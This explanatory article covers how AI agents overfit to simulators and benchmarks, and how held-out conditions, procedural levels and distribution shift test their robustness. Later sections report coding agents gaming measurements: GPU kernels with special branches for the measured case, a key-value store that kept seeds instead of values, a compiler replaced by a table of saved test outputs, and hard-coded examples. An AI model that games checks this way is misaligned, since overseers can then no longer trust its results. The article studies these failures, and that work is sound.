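# How AI agents overfit to simulators, and how held-out conditions and distribution shift test their robustness

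## Agents, simulators and what a benchmark score measures

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes an environment, acts in it and receives a score for the outcome. Developers train and test many agents in a simulator, a program that stands in for the world where the agent will work. It may be a video game, a physics engine, a model of road traffic, a record of past market prices, or a language model that plays the customer (a user simulator). Simulators are cheap and fast, and the agent's mistakes do no real-world damage.

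A simulator has regularities that the real task may lack, such as an apple that always starts near the same spot, a table with fixed friction, or a customer who never changes the subject. An agent overfits to a simulator when it raises its score by relying on regularities that do not hold in other conditions where the task is the same. Researchers look for overfitting by testing agents under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions an agent trained on and those in which it is tested or used. The conclusions they can draw from such a test depend on what the score measures.

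### A robot arm and its simulator

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a study from the Toyota Research Institute, describes a robot with two arms at a table, and a simulated copy of the table, for tasks such as putting an apple into a bin. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action, and here it is a neural network. The network takes in up to six camera images, the position and opening of each gripper, and one sentence of instruction. It outputs a short series of target positions for the grippers. The robot carries out the first eight targets, at ten per second, and then the network computes a new series.

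An episode is one attempt at the task, starting when the table is reset. In the simulator, an episode ends when the task succeeds or time runs out, and a program judges success by checking, for instance, whether the centre of the apple is within a small distance of the centre of the bin. Reward is the number the environment returns after each action. The simplest reward here is 1 at the moment of success and 0 at every other step.

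Two common ways to obtain a policy are reinforcement learning and imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions in the simulator, and a training algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. In imitation learning, the algorithm fits the network to recordings of the task being performed. The Toyota arms learned by imitation from roughly 1,695 hours of demonstrations, only 45 of which came from simulation. Their simulator was used mainly for testing.

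### The Markov decision process

The standard mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process. It has the following parts.

- *States.* A state s is a full description of the environment at one moment: the position and speed of the apple, the bin and every joint of the arm.
- *Actions.* An action a is anything the agent can do at one step, such as moving a gripper to a given point.
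- *Dynamics.* P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the present state is s and the agent takes action a. In a physics engine it follows from the laws of motion together with settings such as mass and friction.
- *Reward.* R(s, a, s′) is the number that the agent receives for that step.
- *Starting states.* p(s₀) is the distribution from which the simulator draws the first state of each episode, for example where the apple lies.

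"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent usually receives an observation o, drawn from a distribution P(o | s), rather than the state s itself. The process is then called "partially observable". For example, the program stores the apple's mass as a number, but camera images don't show it.

The sum of the rewards in an episode is the return. (Many authors shrink later rewards by a discount factor.) One such process describes one environment, whereas a benchmark usually contains many variants. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, handle this with a context c: a random seed, a label or a list of parameters that fixes which variant the agent faces. Let J(π, c) be the expected return of policy π in variant c, and D the distribution from which the benchmark draws its variants.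 The score is then

J(π, D) = the average of J(π, c) over contexts c drawn from D.

With the reward of the apple task, this is simply the success rate.

This number depends as much on D, which somebody chose, as on the policy. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a robustness test for robot policies, aggregates results over 13,200 episodes, with five runs of each combination of 40 tasks, 22 kinds of disturbance and three severities. Ten of the 22 kinds affect vision and two affect the environment, so vision carries 45% of the weight and the environment 9%. Other weights would be equally defensible and could change the policies' ranking.

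The average is also only an estimate. The Toyota study ran 200 episodes per task in simulation and 50 on the real arms. If a policy's true success rate is 80%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points with 200 episodes and about 6 with 50.

### The generalization gap

Write D_train for the conditions of training and D_test for conditions that the developers held out. The generalization gap is the difference between two averages of the kind just defined:

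Gap(π) = J(π, D_train) − J(π, D_test).

A gap between training and test returns can appear even when the distribution doesn't change. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this happens when the training environments are a limited sample from the test distribution. The policy overfits to that sample, so its training return ends up far above its expected return on the rest of the distribution. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies the same measure to tests in which the starting states or dynamics differ from those in training. The measured gap can therefore combine the effect of too few training environments with the effect of a real change in conditions.

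The gap between training and test scores has other weaknesses. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero, and if the two sets of conditions use different reward scales, the size of the gap means little. They recommend the test score as the main measure and the gap as a supplement for someone who needs assurance that an agent will perform in use much as it did in training. A gap can also be small because the agent does badly under the original conditions. In the Toyota study, one policy, whose task was to turn a cup upside down, never left its starting pose in 89 of 200 episodes under nominal conditions, the simulator's normal settings. This failure did not appear under distribution shift.

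### What can change, and when

"Robust to distribution shift" is an incomplete claim until it names the shift. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort shifts by splitting one step of interaction into its factors:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′).

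Each factor has its own source and can change while the others stay the same. For the robot, moving the apple's starting place changes the starting state, tilting the camera changes the observation of the same table, and making the apple slippery changes the dynamics. Reward, the remaining environmental factor, needs more care because changing it can change the task. In a small grid world, Wibowo and colleagues altered the rewards for moving, hitting an obstacle and reaching the target, but kept the target as the goal. Had they rewarded the agent for avoiding the target, its failure would not have been evidence of overfitting. The policy, p(a | s, o), can also shift, for instance when engineers round the network's numbers to run it on cheaper hardware.

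The boundaries are partly a matter of convention. Wibowo and colleagues count a new object colour as a change of starting state, but a moving light or noise added to the agent's actions as a change of dynamics. *LIBERO-MOR* puts action noise, delayed actions and dropped actions in a separate category, so it is safer to compare the actual changes than their labels.

The distinctions matter because agents respond so unevenly. Among the results that Wibowo and colleagues regroup is a policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with a return of 5,751 under nominal conditions. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 on its observations cut the return to 901, while noise with the same standard deviation on its actions left 3,790. (Equal numbers need not mean equally severe disturbances.)

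*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), another benchmark of simulated robot manipulation, distinguishes static shifts, which are set before the episode and stay fixed, from runtime shifts, which begin while the agent is acting. A static test is a poor substitute for a runtime test, because similar changes can have very different effects in the two forms. One policy, LingBot-VA, succeeded in 56.7% of episodes when the receiving object had a new pose from the start, but in only 29.2% when the pose changed midway. With camera changes, it did worse under the static shift (6.3%) than under the runtime shift (60.8%). A late camera change may leave enough of the episode unaffected for the agent to succeed, or the two camera changes may not have been equally severe.

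Conditions can also drift over many episodes while an agent is still learning. Its robustness then depends on how well it recovers as well as how much performance it first loses. In the grid world, Wibowo and colleagues made the obstacles start moving after episode 250 of 400. An agent learning with the DQN algorithm went from 96% success just before the change to an average of 80% after it, and finished at 91%. One learning with PPO, another standard algorithm, went from 73% to 46% and finished at 40%. These figures are means of five runs that varied widely, and the change was sudden, whereas a gripper would wear slowly. The dynamics shift only when the rule governing the obstacles changes, so obstacles that have always moved one cell per step do not cause a shift.

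### New samples, new conditions and the real world

Much early work in reinforcement learning tested a policy in exactly the environment where it had trained, which cannot show whether the policy generalizes. The smallest improvement is to test on new samples from the same distribution, for example by putting the apple in a new position within the range that training covered. The Toyota study's nominal tests in simulation are of this type. An out-of-distribution test uses conditions outside that range. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) distinguishes the two by whether the same process generates the training and evaluation data. Whether a condition is out of distribution therefore depends on how the agent was trained. A friction value can be outside the distribution for an agent trained on one simulator setting but inside it for an agent trained across many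 randomly drawn settings (domain randomization).

An agent can be tested outside its training distribution in several ways. *Contextualize Me* (2022) distinguishes between testing it at friction levels between those it has seen, on goals farther away than any in training, and on familiar goals with lower friction. Success on one of these tests is only weak evidence of how the agent will do on another.

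A real-world test is formally another shift, with reality as an unseen context, but it changes many things at once and nobody has a list of them. In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the same policies in a simulator and on a physical arm, both in the scene matching their training and with the target object altered or moved. The table counts safe successes, meaning tasks completed without breaking a written safety rule, in 30 runs of one household task.

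| Policy | Simulator, familiar scene | Simulator, changed scene | Real arm, familiar scene | Real arm, changed scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 24 | 18 | 26 | 13 |
| π0 | 23 | 15 | 20 | 8 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

Moving π0.5 to the real arm did not measurably lower its count as long as the scene stayed familiar, but changing the scene there halved it. For GR00T N1.6, the move itself caused most of the drop. With 30 runs per cell, π0.5's fall from 24 to 18 is less than two standard errors, while its fall from 26 to 13 is about four. The choice of score also matters. In the last column, π0.5 completed the task unsafely in 14 further runs, so its plain success count was 27 of 30, and by that measure it did not fall.

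Robots sometimes succeed more often in reality than in simulation. The Toyota team tested three tasks in both settings under nominal conditions, and two had higher success rates on the real arms. For one of them, turning a mug upright, the simulator's time limit probably caused the gap, because cutting the real episodes off at the same point gave a similarly low success rate. The other gap remained unexplained.

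### Harder conditions or overfitting?

Suppose now that an arm succeeds with 90% of dry apples and 60% of wet ones. It may have overfitted to dry apples. Wet apples may also just be hard to hold. Let A be the dry conditions and B the wet ones, and let π_A and π_B be policies trained in each. The fall then splits into two parts:

J(π_A, A) − J(π_A, B) = [J(π_A, A) − J(π_B, B)] + [J(π_B, B) − J(π_A, B)].

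The first bracket measures how much harder B is than A, even for an agent trained on B, and the second measures how much π_A loses by having trained elsewhere. If an arm trained on wet apples reaches 62%, difficulty accounts for 28 of the 30 points, but if it reaches 88%, difficulty accounts for 2.

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift in prediction, recommends this comparison, which it calls "test-to-test". Its example is a program that finds wheat heads in photographs, trained on European fields and tested on North American ones. If wheat grows more densely in the test regions, the program will do worse there whatever its training. A fair comparison needs as much training data from the test regions as from the original ones. Such data is usually scarce, so *WILDS* often trains on a mixture of the two and tests only on the new regions. For wheat, the program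 trained on the mixture reached 63.3% accuracy, against 49.6% for the one that had never trained on the new regions. Both were tested on the same regions, so the extra difficulty of the new fields cannot explain that gap. The full comparison is easier in a simulator, which can generate as many wet apples as the test needs, but it is expensive on real hardware. *Contextualize Me* proposes another measure, the optimality gap, which is the best achievable return minus the policy's return. It serves the same purpose when the best achievable return is known.

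A drop in accuracy on new test data does not always mean that a model has overfit to the benchmark. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) tested existing image classifiers on newly collected pictures similar to those in CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell. The study attributed the drop to a small distribution shift between the old and new pictures and found no sign of overfitting, despite years of tuning against the same test pictures. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) repeated the test on a larger benchmark and separated three possible causes of the drop: chance in the sampling of test pictures, adaptation to the old test set, and a difference between the two distributions. It found that the effect of chance was too small to explain the drop on its own.

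Even a large loss in the second bracket doesn't show what caused it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports robot policies that carried out the usual grasp after the experimenters had removed the target object, moved almost identically when meaningless tokens replaced the instruction, and reached for an object's usual place after it had moved. Added difficulty doesn't explain well why a policy would grasp at an object that isn't there. Still, the paper is right not to treat these cases as proof of memorization, because an arm that reaches for the old spot may be replaying a learned movement or may be unable to locate the object in an unfamiliar image.

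## How training and selection fit an agent to one simulator

A policy that grasps at a missing object may have trained only on data where the object was present. Checking for the object does not improve performance on that data, so training does not favour policies that check. Reinforcement learning has the same weakness because it learns from returns, and it cannot distinguish two policies that earn the same return under training conditions, even if one would fail after a small change. Developers can also fit an agent to a simulator without this kind of training, by picking the best of many candidates or running a search that keeps whatever scores best on a fixed test.

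### Shortcuts in Atari games

In the Atari game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The agent controls one, and the game's own program moves the other toward the ball's height, so the opponent's height is a good guide to the ball's. In the ordinary game, a policy that followed the opponent's paddle would return the ball and earn the same reward as one that followed the ball. Researchers use the term "shortcut learning" for relying on a cue, like the opponent's paddle, that accompanies success in training but is not what the task depends on.

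Maps of the pixels that influence the network do not show which policy an agent has learned. For Pong agents, they highlight the ball and both paddles, which does not establish whether the policy depends on the opponent. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) changes the game instead. The source code of Atari games is proprietary, so the program edits the console's memory while the game runs. Pong stores the opponent's vertical position in memory cells 21 and 50. The game overwrites any change to cell 50 at the next step, but a change to cell 21 moves the paddle. In the "Lazy Enemy" version, the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. A policy that ignored the opponent would play as well as before.

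Randomness in training makes an agent rely less on a cue only if it varies that cue. In standard Atari training, the console randomly repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. The opponent in Pong still tracks the ball in every episode, so the agent can still use the shortcut of following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) extended the method to more than 224 variations of more than 33 games. Most of the variations make a game simpler by removing enemies, stopping traffic or freezing moving platforms. Others change colours or shift an object by a few pixels. The team took agents trained only on the original games and tested them on variations of 17 games. The table shows some results for three learning algorithms. Each number is an average over 30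 episodes, excluding the best and worst quarters.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite: ice floes aligned and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
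| Boxing: player's figure turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: all blocks turn red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |

The drops in score are large but uneven. IMPALA's score fell little in Pong, and it had no trouble crossing Freeway's stationary traffic. In Breakout, changing the colour of the blocks did not affect PPO, but changing the colour of the paddle and ball cut its score from 391 to 4. New colours hardly affected agents that received a list of objects instead of pixels, but most of these agents still scored much lower when the gameplay changed.

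Blüml and colleagues also recruited people to play 15 of the games (the paper gives their number as both 128 and 134). Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation for 15. Human scores were higher on the variation than on the original in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly on BankHeist, where the variation sends police cars after the player, and clearly on MsPacman, where it changes the maze. IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15, and the other pixel-based agents did even worse.

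Whether people score higher or lower on the changed game helps to separate added difficulty from the loss due to training elsewhere. If the changed game is easier, difficulty explains none of an agent's drop in score, so training elsewhere must account for a loss at least as large as the drop. Delfosse and colleagues' Pong scores allow both effects to be calculated. A PPO agent trained on the original game scored 16.0 there and −12.6 against the lazy opponent, a drop of 28.6 points. An agent trained against the lazy opponent scored 18.1 against it, so the changed game was 2.1 points easier by this measure, and training on the original game accounts for a loss of 30.7 points.

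In Pong the conclusion can be more specific. Only the opponent's movement changed, so the agent's play must depend on it. This doesn't show that the agent ignores the ball. A still opponent and an approaching ball rarely appeared together in training, so the unfamiliar image may also have disrupted how the network processes the ball.

Kangaroo is harder to interpret. Without the monkeys and coconuts, the player can climb to the joey unharmed, and the people in the 2024 study raised their average score from 2,344 to 12,200. But a PPO agent trained on the safe version also scored 0, so a game that is easier for people is not necessarily easier for an agent to learn from scratch. In the ordinary game, agents score by punching monkeys, which they can't do in the safe version. Their failure there shows that they never learned to climb to the joey, which is a different fault from misreading a cue.

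The human comparison has weaknesses too. Everyone played the variation last, after up to half an hour of practice, so some of the improvement may be practice. Blüml and colleagues also chose the 15 games partly because most agents did badly on the variations, so the results can show that the failure exists but not how common it is. *JAXtari* (2026), a faster reimplementation of the Atari games, has since made such tests easier to run by including ready-made changes to colours and gameplay for each game.

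### The best of a hundred equal agents

Choosing cases by their results distorts benchmark rankings as well, even when nobody trains on the benchmark. Suppose that 100 agents all have a true success rate of 50%, and that each plays 100 episodes. The standard error of each measured rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

If 100 agents each have a true success rate of 50% and are each tested on 100 independent episodes, their scores have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of the 100 scores will, on average, be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or 62.5%. The chance that at least one agent scores 60% or higher is about 94%. On fresh episodes, the top-scoring agent's expected score is 50% again, because it was no better than the others.

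In general, when k equal agents with success rate p play n episodes each, the expected best score is about

p + c √(p(1 − p)/n),

where c is roughly 1.5 for 10 agents, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. The number of candidates has a weaker effect than one might guess. Going from 100 agents to 1,000 lifts the expected winner only from 62.5% to about 66%, whereas playing 10,000 episodes each instead of 100 brings it down to about 51%. This helps to explain why years of tuning against CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test pictures, left no visible sign of overfitting. Robot benchmarks with 50 or 200 episodes per task are far more exposed.

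Every saved network, random seed and hyperparameter setting that developers compared on the test counts as a candidate, including unpublished ones. Finance has standard corrections for the number of strategies tried, but they work only if the count is honest.

Real agents differ in skill, so picking the top scorer tends to find a better agent than average, but it also overstates that agent's success rate. Suppose the true success rates of the 100 agents have a standard deviation of 5 points around 50%, the same size as the measurement error. The best measured score is then expected to be about 68%, while the agent that earned it has an expected true rate of about 59%, so the score overstates its rate by about 9 points. The overstatement is smaller if the agents are near copies of one another and face the same episodes, because their measurement errors are then similar.

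If a simulator's levels and random seeds are fixed, rerunning the top-scoring agent on the same episodes can reproduce a lucky score exactly, which looks like confirmation. Estimating the agent's true performance requires new episodes drawn from the distribution.

So far the candidates existed before the test began. When each new one depends on the scores of earlier ones, the possible inflation grows. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, gives a bound for this case. Let N be the number of randomly drawn test cases, B the range of possible scores, and b the number of bits of feedback that the search has received. With probability at least 1 − β, no candidate's measured score exceeds its true score by more than

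r = B √( ((b + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) ).

Each additional bit can at most double the number of candidates that the search might have submitted, which is where the ln 2 comes from. If a search runs for ten rounds, tests candidates on three cases, and the only feedback is whether each candidate beat the previous best, then r at 95% confidence is 1.33 B. This is more than the whole range of scores, so the measured score guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing the score to within a tenth of the range would take about 530 cases.

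Such a bound covers the worst case, and most searches will inflate their scores by much less. But Gallego also proved that a search can inflate its score at this rate if its programs can recognize which kind of test case they are given. Suppose two kinds of case are equally common in the population. The search submits a program that is fast on one kind and slow on the other, and compares its score with a neutral program's. The difference shows which kind is more frequent in the test set. After repeating this for many pairs, the search builds one program that is fast on the more frequent kind in each pair and slow on the other. This program's true average equals the neutral program's, but its measured score is higher.

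### Code written for the measured case

Gallego then found language models writing programs that treat the measured cases specially, without being told to. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote GPU kernels, small routines that run on a graphics processor, for 10 tasks in scientific computing and 12 in cryptography. In each round, a model received the best kernel so far and its measured speeds, and proposed a revision. The revision replaced the old kernel only if it scored higher on a few fixed configurations, such as certain grid sizes. Gallego kept one further configuration out of the search and measured the final kernel on it once.

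In 53 runs, the final kernel was at least 5% faster than the starting one on the measured configurations. In 16 of these, the gain did not carry over to the held-out configuration, and Gallego then examined why.

| Cause of failure | Cases | Example | Speed-up, measured | Speed-up, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code tuned to the measured configuration | 9 | Fast path for polynomials of degree 2, tested on degree 3 | 8.14× | 0.90× |
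| Wrong results where nothing was measured | 2 | A slightly wrong arithmetic constant | 36.5× | incorrect |
| Method suited to the measured data | 3 | Sorting numbers into buckets, tuned for evenly spread data, tested on skewed data | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| No room for improvement | 2 | Wave simulation already at 97% of the hardware's limit | 1.26× | 1.00× |

Gallego counts the 11 cases in the first two rows as gaming. The degree-2 kernel is an example. The task description required code that worked for any degree and forbade hardcoding the measured values. The kernel met these requirements by reading the degree from memory, but it then branched on whether the degree was 2. Opus 4.7 described this in its notes as specializing for "the benchmark case".

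The sorting kernels contain no such branch. They overfit in the ordinary way, using a method that works well when data spread evenly over the buckets but stalls when most of the data land in a few of them. The failures in the last row are benign, because the new kernel is better but the held-out configuration leaves no room for a measurable improvement. The 16 failures therefore shouldn't all be counted as cheating. Nor do all 37 successes show generalization, because three task descriptions disclosed the held-out configuration by mistake, and in four runs the models wrote a special branch for it and passed. Those branches disappeared in repeat runs without the disclosure.

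"Gaming" is a strong word for some of these kernels, because a fast path for common inputs with a slower general path behind it is normal engineering. On the held-out configuration, seven of the nine tuned kernels ran within about 12% of the starting kernel's speed, but the other two slowed sharply, to 0.34× and 0.23×. The kernel at 0.34× had no suspicious branch. Its rewritten subroutine ran well when the compiler copied it into the program three times, but the held-out mode needed fifteen copies, which exhausted the processor's fast storage. All the runs used one type of chip, with a single run per task and model, so 30% is a rough figure. When Gallego repeated the degree-2 task, the model produced a kernel specialized in a different way, and its held-out speed was again about 0.89×.

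### A store that stored nothing

A key-value store is a database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language-model agents write such a store for a given workload, measure it and revise it. In one run, measured throughput jumped roughly sixfold after about twelve rounds without progress. A human reviewer found a random-number generator in the code for reading data. The benchmark computed each test value from the key and a 16-byte seed, so the store kept only the seed and recomputed the value on each request. Every answer was correct, and the whole workload fitted in memory because the store no longer held the values.

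*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) traces this to two omissions. The written requirements never stated that the store must keep the values clients supply (a requirement gap), and the benchmark used predictable values where real clients send arbitrary ones (a model gap). Overfitting to a simulator involves the second kind of gap. Unpredictable values alone would have exposed this trick, because the store would have failed the existing check that a read returns the last value written. Other omitted requirements, such as keeping data after a crash, would need their own tests. A conversational agent can similarly exploit a simulated customer's predictable habits.

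In another of Liu and colleagues' runs, the agents left out the hash function, which normally spreads keys over the available slots, because the keys in the test data were whole numbers with almost no gaps. With text keys, or numbers spread far apart, different keys would have collided and the store would have returned wrong data. The proposed fix is to shuffle the keys randomly in each run. However, if the real deployment will also have such keys, the shortcut is a sensible optimization rather than overfitting, and the developers should write that property of the keys into the specification.

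### Agents built from two examples

A blunter form of exploitation is memorizing the tests. *SpecBench* (2026) describes a coding agent that was supposed to write a C compiler but instead ran the public test programs through an existing compiler and saved the outputs in a 2,900-line table. *SpecBench* distinguishes this from a less deliberate failure, in which an agent passes the test for each feature but never builds the shared structure the features need to work together.

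Both kinds of failure may contribute to the results in *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026). In this benchmark, a coding agent builds another agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs, from a written requirement and two example cases. The coding agent can test its work on the examples. The evaluators then freeze the finished agent and score it from 0 to 100 on six unseen cases.

Of the 50 runs that started from scratch, 11 ended development with at least 90 points on the examples. Those 11 averaged 9.9 points on the unseen cases, and one had hard-coded its two examples. The average for all 50 runs on the unseen cases was 11.2, so a near-perfect score on the examples did not indicate a better product.

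Overfitting alone does not explain the fall from above 90 to 9.9. The unseen cases deliberately test parts of the written requirement that the examples leave out. Of the 270 unseen-case executions that Wang and colleagues traced, 58.1% also failed a basic validity check, nearly always because of an error or a timeout. Repeating all ten tasks with two and a half times the time limit removed the timeouts but left a gap, with averages of 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the unseen cases.

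Another group of tasks in the benchmark gives a cleaner comparison, because the development and unseen cases come from the same pool. In these tasks, the coding agent improves an existing agent. The selected versions gained 13.1 points on the development cases and 1.8 on the unseen ones. Part of that gap arises because the evaluators kept the version with the highest development score, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be inflated. Another part comes from overfitting that is visible in the code. On one task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote code that sorted incoming requests by keyword and sent each to instructions written for the categories it had seen. This gained 59.4 points on the development cases and lost 15.1 on the unseen ones.

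More examples helped only up to a point. On the PDF task, the average score on unseen cases was 0 with no examples, 34.3 with two, and 33.2 with four. On a task that turns documents into slides, the average fell from 33.5 with two examples to 15.2 with four. That drop may be chance, because each setting had only three runs and scores varied widely between runs.

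## Test levels the agent has never seen

Two or four example cases are very few to learn a task from, and writing more by hand is slow. In games, a program called a level generator can build the levels instead. It takes a number called a seed and uses it to lay out the platforms, enemies and rewards. The same seed always gives the same level, and a new seed almost always gives a new one. This method, called procedural generation, lets researchers hold out thousands of levels with very little extra work.

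### Training on some seeds, testing on others

The procedure has four steps.

1. Pick N seeds. Their levels form the training set.
2. Train the agent for a fixed number of steps, drawing one of the N levels at random for each episode.
3. Freeze the policy and run it on levels from other seeds, with no further learning.
4. Repeat with other values of N and plot the training score and the test score against N.

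The number of training steps has to stay the same throughout. Otherwise the agents with more levels would also get more practice.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents on unseen levels of CoinRun, a simple platform game they created. The character starts at the far left, a coin lies at the far right, and touching an obstacle ends the episode. They trained agents for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on a practically unlimited supply. They repeated the experiment five times with new training sets. The table shows the percentage of levels solved by a three-layer network and by a deeper one.

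| Training levels | Three-layer, training | Three-layer, unseen | Deeper, training | Deeper, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved nearly all of those levels but failed on a third of the new ones. The agent with unlimited levels saw about 2 million different levels in training. If the other agents played a similar number of episodes, the one with 100 levels played each about 20,000 times, and the one with 16,000 played each about 125 times. Even with 16,000 training levels, the three-layer network's success rate on unseen levels was 2.5 percentage points lower than with unlimited levels.

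The gap between training and test scores can shrink because the test score rises or because the training score falls. Going from 100 to 16,000 training levels cut the three-layer network's gap from 32.7 points to 1.7, but a third of that reduction came from a fall in its training score. The deeper network had almost the same gap, 1.8 points, with only 4,000 training levels, and it solved 95.9% of the unseen levels, compared with 87.6% for the three-layer network. This is a practical reason to report the test score first, as Kirk and colleagues recommend.

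The number of training levels needed depends on the game. In randomly generated mazes, the deeper network, now with a memory component, still had a gap of 12 points after training on 16,000 levels, and the gap disappeared only at around 128,000. In a harder version of CoinRun with coins scattered over many platforms, the gap had almost disappeared by 6,400 levels, but the test score kept rising, from 11.4 at that point to 15.9 with unlimited levels. The training score also rose, which is odd because a larger training set is normally harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an accidental curriculum, since a large set is more likely to contain levels where the agent can learn skills useful in the others.

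"Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning" also tested ways to make agents trained on a fixed set of 500 CoinRun levels perform better on new ones. Standard methods for reducing overfitting in image recognition, such as penalizing large network weights or covering random patches of the picture, helped. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones helped more, though those agents also trained for twice as long. Random actions probably help here because they push the character off a route it has memorized in one level, whereas in Pong they left the opponent's behaviour unchanged.

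### Sixteen games and 500 levels

Results from CoinRun, a single game, might not hold for other games, so Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) built Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels that includes CoinRun. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, they trained agents for 200 million steps per game on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between performance on training levels and unseen levels took as many as 10,000 training levels.

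Measuring the full curve takes a lot of compute, since one training run on one game takes about 24 hours on a graphics processor. The standard Procgen test therefore measures only one point on the curve, where agents train on 500 levels and are then tested on unseen ones. Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 because agents begin to generalize at around that number. A method that does well on this test is good at learning from few levels, but it may not be the best when levels are unlimited.

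Another of their experiments imitated the usual way of training agents on Atari games. The agent always played the same levels in the same order and started again from the first level when it failed. In most games it became competent at the first several levels, but when the order was random at test time, it had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Agents rarely got past the twentieth level, so in effect they had trained on fewer than 20. Based on the CoinRun curve, training on so few levels would be enough to predict a poor result.

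Both benchmarks belong to an older but still active line of work in which a small network learns one game from scratch. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (Andres, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) describes Procgen and MiniGrid (a set of generated grid worlds with rooms, doors and keys) as widely adopted. They used both to study how recordings of earlier play speed up learning, and found that recordings from many different levels helped more than recordings of near-perfect play. For the large general models that companies now release, the comparable test is ARC-AGI-3, which uses whole games that only a small group of people has seen.

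### What the generator never produces

The coin in CoinRun is always at the far right, so a policy that ran right and dodged obstacles without recognizing the coin would solve as many levels as one that looked for it. This would also be true on unseen levels, no matter how many seeds were held out, because new seeds vary the layout within the generator's range but don't change the physics or the generator's fixed patterns, such as the coin's position. A high score on these levels shows interpolation, meaning that the agent succeeds on cases within the range it trained on.

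Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, tested for this by adding human-designed levels. They wrote level generators for four arcade games, each with a difficulty setting from 0 to 1. Training difficulty was fixed in some runs, while in others it started at 0, rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss. The agents then played 30 unseen generated levels at full difficulty and five human-designed ones. The table gives average scores as a share of the maximum, for whichever training scheme did better on the generated levels.

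| Game | Unseen generated levels | Five human-designed levels |
|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | 63% | 45–76% |
| Zelda | 66% | 11–47% |
| Boulderdash | 28% | 10–20% |
| Frogs | 57% | 0% on all five |

In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers, the agent won more than half of the hardest generated levels but none of the human-designed ones. Justesen and colleagues call this overfitting "on a higher level", to the distribution of levels instead of to single levels. It didn't happen in Solarfox, although that result comes from a single training run. The drop in Boulderdash is partly due to the scale, because the human-designed levels contain more points. The agent's raw scores on them (5 to 10) were close to its score on generated levels (8).

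In Zelda, agents trained on four of the five human-designed levels scored 1.91 out of 8 on the fifth, which they had never played. Agents trained for the same number of steps on an unlimited supply of generated levels scored at most 0.96 on that level, and longer training did not raise their score. On generated levels, the agents trained on human-designed levels scored 2.37, while those trained on generated levels scored 4.28. Training on four human-designed levels therefore prepared agents better for the fifth than training on unlimited generated ones, though this is only one test level and all of these scores are low.

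Justesen and colleagues compared the human-designed levels with 1,000 generated levels per game by placing both on a two-dimensional map, using principal component analysis, which compresses many measurements into a few. One human-designed Frogs level lay far from everything else because it has a river on the starting row, which the generator never produces. The generators can make around 10²⁴ different levels per game at high difficulty, but even that many levels can lack features found in human-designed ones. Distance on the map predicted failure poorly, however. The agent failed on the other four human-designed Frogs levels even though they lay near a cluster of generated ones, yet it scored some points on the five human-designed Boulderdash levels, which were all distant outliers.

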